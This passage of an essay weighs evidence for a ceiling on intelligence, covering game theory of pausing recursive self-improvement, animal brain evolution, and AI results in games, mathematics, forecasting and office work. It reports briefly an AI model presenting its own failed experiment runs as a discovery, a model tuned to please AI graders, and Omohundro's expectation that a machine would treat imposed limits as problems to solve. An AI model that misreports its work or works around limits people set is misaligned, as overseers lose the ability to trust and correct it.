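This argument holds only if there are resources left to claim, or if the growing machine can take what others have. Bostrom points out that competitors may already have secured everything within reach of an agent that starts late. Selection also favours whoever gathers the most resources, who may not be the cleverest. Bacteria have no brains, yet they far outweigh all the animals on Earth. If better thinking beyond some level didn't help machines expand, selection would lead to bigger minds, or more of them, but not smarter ones.

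A single dominant power could prevent the process. Bostrom calls an agent without serious rivals a singleton, and lists reasons why one might leave a technology undeveloped. For example, it might have no use for the technology, have promised not to build it, or fear that rebels would get it. It would also have no arms race to win. But Bostrom thinks that singletons with a very wide range of goals would still want unlimited resources, so a general stop would be possible under a singleton but not likely.

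An enforced agreement among many machines could also work. Salib thinks machines might keep agreements better than people do, because they may be able to show each other their code and there would be few of them at first. They would need to detect violations early. After fifty years, the machine that kept growing would hold only about 3% of all resources, and the others could still easily stop it.

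### Stops that people impose

People might try to agree on a limit before machines can. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries, that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Whoever starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to each side. If both start, each side's expected damage is 2*r*.

Suppose *r* is 0.75. A party that starts alone gains 0.25, while the other loses 0.75. If both start, each loses 0.5. Each party is better off by 0.25 if it starts, whatever the other does, so both start, although both would prefer that neither did. An agreement to hold back would need enforcement, because each party would gain by breaking it. If *r* is 0.25, both gain from going ahead and neither wants a limit. If *r* is 1.5, starting hurts even the party that does it, so no agreement is necessary.

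The game changes if a single disaster would ruin everything, so that a second would add no damage. With *r* at 1.5, neither party wants to start first, but if one is going to start anyway, the other may as well start too and at least get the benefit. Conitzer compares the two parties to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles to save the house, but not if the other is going to light them anyway. An agreement would need less policing here, because each side wants to keep it as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

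Some proposals from 2026 would delay further self-improvement until somebody judged that certain conditions had been met. In October, Conitzer attended a meeting organised by the AI safety group FAR.AI, where he and others tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer adds that people could turn a gradual process into a clear decision by defining a red line. He also mentions a post in which the AI company Anthropic encourages work on ways to slow down or pause.

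*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a limit that AI systems would enforce themselves. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems will not help it trample on other countries. For the guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked it. This would restrict the kind of successor that gets built more than its capability. The paper warns that steering behaviour across many generations is presumably even harder than steering it in one system, and that the same technique could lock in bad principles.

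Better chips would make no difference at a true ceiling, but chips that improved while a legal limit was in force would help anyone who later broke it. If chp performance doubled every two years during a ten-year ban, anyone who broke the ban at the end would have chips 32 times as good as those at the start, and might advance much faster than anyone could have before the ban. The level of an imposed stop also depends on what people fear and what inspectors can measure, so it is little evidence of how far intelligence could go.

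A government that set a limit on machine intelligence might have to defend it against rival countries and the machines themselves, whereas a natural ceiling would need no enforcement. Omohundro expects a machine whose goals call for self-improvement to treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

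## What differences between species show

Animals provide the only long record of minds becoming more capable. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution got from worms with a few hundred nerve cells to people, with nobody imposing a limit. To argue that intelligence could go well beyond the human level, some writers point to how widely abilities differ between species, and others to how long brains kept growing among our ancestors.

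### From worms to people

The best-studied roundworm has 302 neurons and can do little more than find food and avoid some poisons. Crows make tools, chimpanzees form alliances, and people have been to the Moon. Bostrom says the differences between people take up only a short stretch of a scale this long. The human brain is only about three times the size of a great ape's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. If such a modest increase came with such a large gain in power, it would be surprising if no further gain were possible. Humans are just the cleverest species on one planet, so they are probably not the cleverest there could be.

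In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that we are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we fill that role because we got there first. If intelligence rises slowly over millions of years and civilisation takes only a few thousand, the first species to build one will be only just clever enough. This is a good reason to think that evolution could have made us more intelligent. It doesn't show how much higher intelligence could go, because the limit could be only slightly above our level.

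Chollet argued that if a better brain were enough to bring great power, the people with the highest IQs would already have exceptional control over the world. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that even these people have ordinary human brains. Sex reshuffles genes in every generation. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution can hardly favour such a rare combination, so any complicated mental machinery has to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his life is weak evidence of what such a brain could do. Similarly, it would have been a mistake to conclude that no primate would ever build a rocket because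 the smartest chimpanzee can't.

Yudkowsky uses this to test arguments that minds can't go far beyond the human level, by asking whether the same reasoning would have ruled out people. Chollet's claim that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them fails the test, because it applied to chimpanzees too. Some arguments pass, since Deutsch can say that our ancestors crossed the only threshold there is, and people can't predict coin tosses any better than chimpanzees can.

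### Counting neurons

Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability. Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, and an elephant's brain is larger than a person's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. Her laboratory turns brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, which are much easier to count than cells in a solid brain. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons. She estimates the neuron counts of our extinct relatives from the volume of their skulls.

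| Species | Neurons in the brain (billions) | Energy the brain needs (kilocalories a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 168 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 198 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 | 162–210 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 | 372 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 | 456–540 |
| Modern humans | 86 | 516 |

The energy figures follow from her finding that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whether they belong to a mouse or a person.

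Primates fit unusually many neurons into a given volume of brain. A rodent with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as large, because the neurons get bigger too. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about ten or eleven times as large. A rodent with a brain the size of ours would have about 12 billion neurons. The African elephant has 257 billion, three times the human number. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, where they may help to control the body, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. People have roughly 17 billion in the cerebral cortex alone, and Herculano-Houzel argues in *The human advantage* (2016) that no other animal has as many there.

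By Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that happens to be very large. If she is right that the number of neurons explains most of our cognitive advantage, evolution got from apes to people largely by adding more of the same tissue, and adding still more might have brought further gains. But her evidence for the top of the range comes from a single species, and other differences between brains may matter too. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works. If enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to make a human, he argues, humans would have evolved much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly. Herculano-Houzel thinks the delay occurred because our ancestors couldn't find enough food to run a larger brain.

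### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

Neuron counts matter here only if they correlate with ability, which is hard to compare across species. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks. In one, an animal learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in from the side, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food it could see. In the other, the animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move the food and had to search in the new place. Species with larger brains did better, while social group size made little difference.

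Later experiments complicated this result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) found that these birds did as well with the tube as great apes do, although their brains are far smaller. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) points out that brain size still predicted scores among birds. Cats also matched the apes, and *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* concludes that the size of the apparatus mattered rather than the size of the brain. In a 2025 reanalysis of the task with the moving food, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, only monkeys and apes beat chance, and larger brains went with better scores only among them. However, that analysis included just three bird species.

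Larger brains therefore seem to go with better self-control among closely related species, but the relationship doesn't hold between animals whose brains are built differently. The tube test may also be too easy to show which species is cleverest, since cats, ravens and gorillas do equally well on it.

### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were old enough to talk but too young for school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as someone moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, or raking in food with a stick. Others were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing finger, or working out what someone was trying to do.

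On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people are born with a special talent for learning from other people, and that most other human abilities develop from it.

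The comparison has some weaknesses. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the test compared mature apes with children whose brains still had years of growth ahead. All the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. It's also unclear what an ape's average social score measures. In a more recent study, researchers tested 48 great apes repeatedly over a year and a half, and Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* reports that an ape's score on one social task did not predict its score on another. Still, the comparison makes it harder to treat chimpanzees and people as differing only in their position on a single scale of intelligence.

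### Brains that kept growing

The second argument from animals concerns the fossil record. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the fact that brain tissue uses a lot of energy. A person's brain uses a fifth of the body's energy by Yudkowsky's figure, and a quarter by Herculano-Houzel's. The same energy could go to muscles or the immune system. Evolution favours animals that use energy where it produces the most descendants, so the last calorie used by the brain should add about as many descendants as the last calorie used for anything else.

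Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough uses better light bulbs to cut the electricity bill. But our ancestors' brains grew roughly threefold over several million years. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains kept producing better thinking, and that the benefits of better thinking kept outweighing the energy it used.

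A simple model shows that more productive neurons can favor a larger brain even when thinking has diminishing returns. Let *n* be the number of neurons, *e* the amount of useful thinking each one does and *k* the burden it places on the animal. Suppose the benefit of thinking is the square root of the total amount, so that four times as much thinking brings only twice the benefit. The animal does best when √(*en*) − *kn* is highest, which happens at *n* = *e*/(4*k*²). If each neuron does twice as much useful thinking, the best number of neurons doubles.

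If returns diminish faster, so that every doubling of thinking adds the same benefit, the animal maximises log(*en*) − *kn* instead. The best brain size is then 1/*k*, however productive the neurons are. If returns diminish faster still, more productive neurons make the best size smaller. So if better neurons drove the growth, returns must have diminished more slowly than logarithmic returns do, if they diminished at all.

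But the model also shows another way for brains to grow. If brains become half as hard to fuel, so that *k* halves, the best size doubles even when returns are logarithmic. Herculano-Houzel thinks something like this happened. The 60 billion neurons our ancestors gained needed about 360 extra kilocalories a day, which great apes probably couldn't get from their diet. Cooking makes food quicker to eat and gives more energy per mouthful. If brains grew because energy became easier to get, their growth is weaker evidence about the returns to thinking than Yudkowsky supposes. Both causes probably contributed, but nobody knows how much each did.

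Yudkowsky also argues that if improvements had been getting much harder to find, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than it did. By his rough dates, it took 1.8 million years, while the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million. On Herculano-Houzel's estimates, the earlier step added about 10 billion neurons per million years and the later one about 13 billion. Growth therefore sped up in absolute terms, though it slowed slightly in percentage terms, from about 24% per million years to 20%. Neither trend looks like a brain nearing a limit, although neuron counts are only a proxy for ability.

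Genetics supports his argument. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more descendants has only a 6% chance of spreading through a species, and when it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would fall to 0.06% and the time would rise to 87,500 generations, or around two million years. If each improvement to the brain had brought so small an advantage, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

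All this evidence comes from brains with between about 30 billion and 90 billion neurons. We can reasonably expect the same pattern to hold in slightly larger brains, but we know very little about whether it would hold in vastly larger ones.

### The objection from culture

Herrmann's results with toddlers suggest that our power may come less from clever individuals than from the knowledge that people pass on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued this in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, and the essay *Limits to Learning* applies the argument to AI. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived, because the explorers didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. The Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing the system we use now. Almost everything clever that a person does was first worked out by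 somebody else. *Limits to Learning* concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none".

If so, the Moon landing is poor evidence for what a better brain can do. When every discovery dies with its discoverer, a species never gets further than one lifetime of discoveries. Once some discoveries survive, knowledge can build up for thousands of years. That change may happen only once, and a still better brain wouldn't repeat it.

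*Limits to Learning* overstates its case about individuals. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up around people who fed and cared for them, yet they had not learned to talk, while the toddlers had been talking for about a year. An explorer could have learned from the Inuit how to build an igloo, but a chimpanzee couldn't. Yudkowsky suspects that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if someone connected their brains so that they could share skills directly. Culture and brains seem to depend on each other, and the essay itself says that culture drove the growth of the brain.

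It is harder to judge whether people have already had most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky suggests that we may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because minds that could copy skills directly to each other would be much further along. He also gives the opposing argument that the first 1% may matter more than the other 99%, because it turns stagnation into growth, while the rest only makes growth faster. Against this, he points to the printing press. Europeans could already speak and write, but a cheaper way to copy books still seems to have changed their civilisation more than one would expect if they had already had most of the gains.

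*Superintelligence 8*, part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests instead that if better ways to store and pass on knowledge made people powerful, still better ways might make machines powerful, even if no single machine were especially clever. In the discussion below it, one reader thought that people 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of someone with modern technology. Another replied that those people had already spread over the whole planet, unlike chimpanzees.

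The cultural explanation therefore weakens the inference from chimpanzees to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence has a ceiling. Tripling the size of the human brain might increase its power much less than the last tripling did, but it could still increase it.

### The crowd at the level of apes

*Limits to Learning* also points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have all evolved roughly similar abilities, though many are only distantly related. When separate lineages evolve similar traits, a constraint is often keeping them from going further. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar shapes because only a few shapes work well for swimming fast.

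In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles (2024) argues that nearly every species stays below a first ceiling on intelligence because clever animals are good at cheating one another. This limits them to small groups, which can't support the division of labour that advanced thought requires. In his view, only language allowed our ancestors to rise above it.

The limit that holds other animals back can't be a limit on intelligence in general, because humans are well past it. The distribution of intelligence across species also counts slightly against a ceiling at the human level. If evolution had pushed several lineages up against such a ceiling, we would expect to find other species at our level, just as we find many fast swimmers with the same shape. Instead, several species cluster around the level of apes and crows, and only humans are above it.

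Yudkowsky takes the fact that no other species is close to us in intelligence as evidence that returns to better thinking did not fall. By contrast, many species are poisonous, and none is far more poisonous than all the rest. He argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been harder than the last, other species should have caught up while our ancestors struggled with the next step. This is less convincing than his argument about brain size. Once culture began to advance quickly, no other species had time to follow, whatever the returns were. Our ancestors also had near-equals until recently. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do and died out only about 40,000 years ago.

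### Rivals and mates

Brains might have grown for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. A peacock's tail is large because peahens prefer large tails, and it doesn't help the peacock fly. If our ancestors chose the cleverest mates, someone only slightly cleverer than the neighbours could have had many more children. The same applies to competition for status, where outwitting a rival brings an advantage and the rival's children then have to be cleverer too. Brains could keep growing this way even if each increase brought very little practical benefit.

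Yudkowsky accepts that social competition would inflate the apparent value of intelligence, and that we should discount his argument to the extent that it happened. A machine working out the shape of a protein gains nothing extra from being slightly better than its rivals. The evidence for social competition is mixed. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which primates living in larger groups had relatively larger brains, but group size did not strongly predict self-control in MacLean's 36 species.

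Even if human intelligence evolved mainly through social and sexual rivalry, it later allowed people to invent calculus, which their ancestors hadn't needed for that rivalry. This suggests that extra intelligence can be useful far beyond the purpose for which it evolved, but it doesn't show how useful the next increase would be.

### Why the growth stopped

Human brains have not kept growing. Neanderthals' brains may have been larger than ours, and Yudkowsky accepts that recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger human brains. He also accepts that the benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off. If that happened because a better brain could no longer think of anything more useful, people would be near a ceiling.

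The resources a brain needs are a simpler explanation. In the model above, a brain stops growing when one more neuron uses as many resources as it brings in, which can happen while further neurons would still be very useful. A larger head also makes birth more dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that the birth canal sets a hard limit, because many people with unusually large heads are born without killing their mothers. But a small increase in risk would be enough to cancel out a small benefit from a larger brain.

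Miles has a third explanation, which he treats as a permanent second ceiling. He argues that once people live in large societies held together by shared ideas, the cleverest no longer have an evolutionary advantage, so people stop evolving to be cleverer. He concludes that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100, but any population averages 100 on a test scaled to it, so the number is meaningless. His premise is also doubtful. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 study which found that human genes may have changed up to a hundred times faster since the start of farming, though much of that change probably concerned things like digesting milk. Even if Miles is right that human intelligence has reached an evolutionary plateau, that places no limit on minds that engineers build.

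Differences between living people also suggest that the demands of a better brain, rather than a ceiling, limited human intelligence. Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, so size accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in scores. Good nutrition in childhood could explain some of this link by improving both. John von Neumann was far more productive than most scientists, yet his brain was less than twice the average size. A human head therefore has enough space and energy for better thinking than the average, so at least the average person is not at a ceiling.

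The human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts, which is less than an old-fashioned light bulb uses. If the demands of finding food and being born stopped our brains from growing, a machine without those constraints would not have to stop at the same point.

### From animals to machines

A trend among animals applies to machines only if the same things are difficult for evolution and for engineers. Yudkowsky thinks each improvement should generally be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because evolution can't plan. Almost no animal has a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless and evolution keeps only changes that help at once. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and build towards it. On this view, if there was no barrier to evolution between apes and people, there probably won't be one for engineers there either.

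Yudkowsky considers a case where this would go wrong. Suppose engineers took eighty years to build a machine as clever as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to get from there to the human level. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years over the first part and less than two million over the second, so the part that was quicker for evolution would have been harder for the engineers. This would astonish Yudkowsky, because people and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing, and thinks anyone who could bake the cake should be able to ice it.

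Machines, however, have not developed the way animals did. Language models learned to write essays before any robot could climb a tree as well as a squirrel. They also began with a civilisation's written knowledge, which no animal had, so they could run into difficulties that did not arise in evolution, such as a shortage of good data or of people able to judge their work. The animal record is therefore a weak guide to how hard it is to build each level of machine intelligence.

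If all minds faced a limit just above the human level, brains should have shown signs of it as they approached. The signs we have point instead to limits on how much food an animal can get to fuel its brain and how large a head can fit through the pelvis at birth. That makes a universal ceiling just above people unlikely. But no species much cleverer than people has ever evolved, so we can't tell from comparing species whether a ceiling lies at ten times human ability or a billion times.

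## How far machines have passed people where it can be measured

Machines have already passed people at some tasks, so unlike animals, they can provide evidence about what happens above the human level. For a few of those tasks, we also have a fair idea of the best possible performance. If the human level were a barrier, machines' improvement should have slowed when they reached it, whatever the task. If it slowed only on tasks where the best people were already close to perfect, the limit comes from the task rather than from a barrier at the human level.

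### Checkers, chess and Go

The American mathematician Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten competitive games of checkers between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 1992 he won a championship match against Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. In 2007 Chinook's makers proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A perfect player would probably have drawn most of its games against Tinsley too, and won only when he made a rare mistake. Machines levelled off barely above the best human at checkers because he already played almost perfectly.

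Chess left far more room above the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs went on improving for decades. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, while the leading programs are rated about 3,600 on lists based on games between programs. The two scales are only loosely connected, because people hardly ever play programs in serious games now. If they were the same scale, a gap of 700 points would give the program odds of more than 50 to one. Goldfeder and colleagues add that it isn't particularly difficult now to write a program that plays much better than Carlsen.

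Chess programs may be getting close to their ceiling. When two of the best play each other from the normal starting position, they nearly always draw, so the organisers of computer tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side. The best human players also draw a lot, and they drew all 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship match. Most experts believe perfect chess is a draw, which would leave a perfect player little to gain. If it won one game in fifty against today's best program and drew the rest, its rating would be only seven points higher, though it might do better by steering for positions the program plays badly. If progress in chess programs has slowed, it did so hundreds of rating points above the best human.

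In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so players can measure the gap between them in stones. Before computers played well, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect opponent. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then widely considered the best player in the world, and won. Top professionals now need roughly two or three stones for a fair game against the strongest programs.

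So the professionals' guess was either about right or somewhat too low, because these programs are not perfect. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading program called KataGo in 14 games out of 15. He used a tactic that another program had discovered and that hardly any human player would have fallen for. He slowly encircled a group of KataGo's stones while drawing its moves elsewhere.

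AI Impacts holds that people were far from the best possible play at Go, but whether they were depends on the scale. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739 points, and AlphaGo Zero, announced 19 months later, at 5,185. That difference implies odds of about 4,000 to one that AlphaGo Zero would win a game between them. Measured in handicap stones, however, a complete beginner is about thirty stones weaker than a strong amateur, while the best machines are perhaps three stones stronger than the best people. By that measure, the best people had already covered most of the distance between a beginner and the best machines.

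Neither scale shows a pause at the level of the champion. According to AI Impacts' histories of the games, machines took about half a century to go from beginner to champion level in chess and about thirty years in Go. This doesn't fit Bostrom's picture of a train that goes through the human station in moments, and it suggests that the human range is wide, at least for machines that start from nothing. But programs that reached the top of that range kept improving, except in checkers, where they had no room left to improve.

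### Mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test than board games, which are narrow and have fixed rules. A critic could say that machines passed people at board games because evolution never prepared anyone to play them. Mathematics has no known upper limit, and the people who are best at it have spent their lives on it.

The research group Epoch AI runs a test called FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported at the model's release. This rise took about 14 months, compared with half a century in chess, though the models of 2025 were already capable. Scores will now level off because the test has almost no unsolved problems left. To see whether ability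 has levelled off too, we have to look at problems that nobody had solved.

Machines have solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be run backwards, and that Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. In a Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda writes that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of flowing liquids, in 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as showing that a fluid under an outside force can reach a point in finite time where the equations break down. Three years earlier, OpenAI had been pleased that its models could do grade-school arithmetic.

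OpenAI also has a computer-checked proof for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind the forces inside atoms. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Among other things, the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate.

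Many of the best mathematicians who ever lived had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. So there was no plateau at the human level in proving theorems, or only one too short to notice.

The Riemann proof also bears on Deutsch's view that people could understand anything a machine discovers. The version that the proof checker Lean could verify was 17.4 million lines long. At a line a minute, eight hours a day, a reader would need 99 years to finish it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in about five months. Alpöge's account took four pages, and by the end of November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published an explanation of the central steps, according to *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Deutsch would have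 predicted this, although the fact that a machine did the shortening complicates his case.

These results show that machines can find things that people had failed to find in 167 years. That is a substantial kind of superiority, but it doesn't show that machines can think thoughts that people can't.

These results also leave part of mathematics unmeasured. People posed all of these problems, and a checker could confirm when the machine had succeeded. There is no such check for whether a new definition is worth having, or whether a question will still interest anyone in fifty years. Newton and Leibniz are famous for inventing calculus, which nobody had set as a problem. A machine might be far better than people at proving theorems and no better than a good professor at deciding which theorems are worth proving.

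### Forecasts

Forecasts of elections and wars can also be checked, but the outcomes arrive slowly and luck affects all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that irreducible error will keep AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people at this kind of forecasting.

Forecasting results so far don't settle the question. In October 2025, the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had an average error of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101 (adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better). The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to a tie around the end of 2026. The tie seems to have come slightly early, since *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best programs and the best people about level by mid-2026.

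We would see a tie whether machines were about to stop at the limit or were on their way past it. The difference should show up over the next year or two, but it will be hard to detect. In the earlier example of a candidate with a true 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster scored about 0.02 better on average than a person who said 56%. But on any single question, luck moves the gap between their scores by several times that much, and the person scores better whenever the candidate loses. We would need about 170 separate questions of this kind to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster wasn't just lucky.

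Political questions are also rarely independent, since one surprising war can decide twenty of them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore go years without being proved wrong, even if machines have a real advantage that would make money in a betting market.

### Work without an answer key

Most jobs have no proof checker or final score, and the work is judged by whether a boss or client is satisfied. Epoch AI tried to measure this kind of work in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

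Epoch judged the models' work against its requirements for employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, regard that as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of Epoch's clean charts to copy.

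Epoch tried again in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models reached the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of other tests. However, two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

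They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may matter more than the scores, because machine researchers with the same bias could make a slowdown at the human level permanent. The next round of training could equally well fix it.

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on the third version of ARC, the puzzle test Chollet designed, but struggled to work out what its users wanted. The perfect score depended on extra software from OpenAI; with the standard set-up, the model got 70.3%. Mowshowitz thinks it is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user had in mind. It scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, no better than its predecessor. So a model can get better at problems with definite answers without improving at open-ended work, as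 we would expect if ability can grow only as fast as someone can mark the results.

But Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier. If the two rounds are comparable, that gain is evidence against a plateau. Scores have also risen over a longer period on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many of 240 real freelance projects an AI agent completes well enough for a client to accept. The best agent managed 2.5% in late 2025. El País reports that Fable 5.2 managed 41.25% in November 2026, almost twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5.

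People still beat machines at some games. In Slay the Spire, where the player builds a deck of cards and fights through a tower, the best models went in six months from hardly ever winning at the basic level of difficulty to winning more than 90% of the time. At the hardest level, the best model wins 20% of its games, while Mantell and Stewart put the best people at about 85%, a gap that tests at the basic level alone would not have shown.

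Unlike chess and open mathematical problems, Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects can't measure performance above the level of a competent professional. A model that far surpassed every employee at Epoch would score 100%, and so would a model just good enough to hire. Scores on these tests will therefore flatten at the human level however capable the machines become. To find out whether machines go beyond that level, somebody would have to compare their work with the best human work and decide which was better, and in graphic design or business strategy the experts may not agree.

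The clearest cases of machines beating people come from games and mathematics, partly because people can measure success in these fields, and this makes machines easy to train. There was also no evolutionary pressure for people to be good at them. Goldfeder and colleagues point to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. People might be much closer to the best possible performance at reading a friend's mood than at proving theorems. The record in mathematics shows that the human level isn't a general barrier, but it doesn't show how far above that level it's possible to go in other fields.

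### Clever machines in an ordinary economy

Even if machines are now cleverer than people in several fields, daily life and the economy have changed little. Smith points out in Noahpinion that people still drive to work and sit in front of a computer. Productivity in the United States has grown at a decent but unremarkable rate, employment hasn't been seriously disrupted, and there are slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years ago. Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He suggests talking to Anthropic's Fable 5 for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends, and asking yourself who is smarter.

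Sosin takes the lack of drama as a sign that intelligence itself brings less than people expected, but an hour of conversation is a poor test of that. Talking for an hour with Kasparov and with a decent club player wouldn't show which of them would win at chess. Conversation may be one of the activities in which people are already close to the best possible performance.

Another, more mundane explanation is that machines haven't yet passed people at whole jobs. If a model does 65% of what a task requires, someone still has to find and fix the other 35%, which can take nearly as long as doing the task from scratch. Hong and colleagues think this may be why the economic effects lag behind the test scores. They had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If this explanation is right, the economic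 gains come one task at a time, as models become reliable enough at each task that nobody needs to check their work.

Figures from inside the AI companies fit this account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse at real work than the usual tests suggest, because test designers choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Ethan Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most computer work, still finds in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it falls well behind people in important areas.

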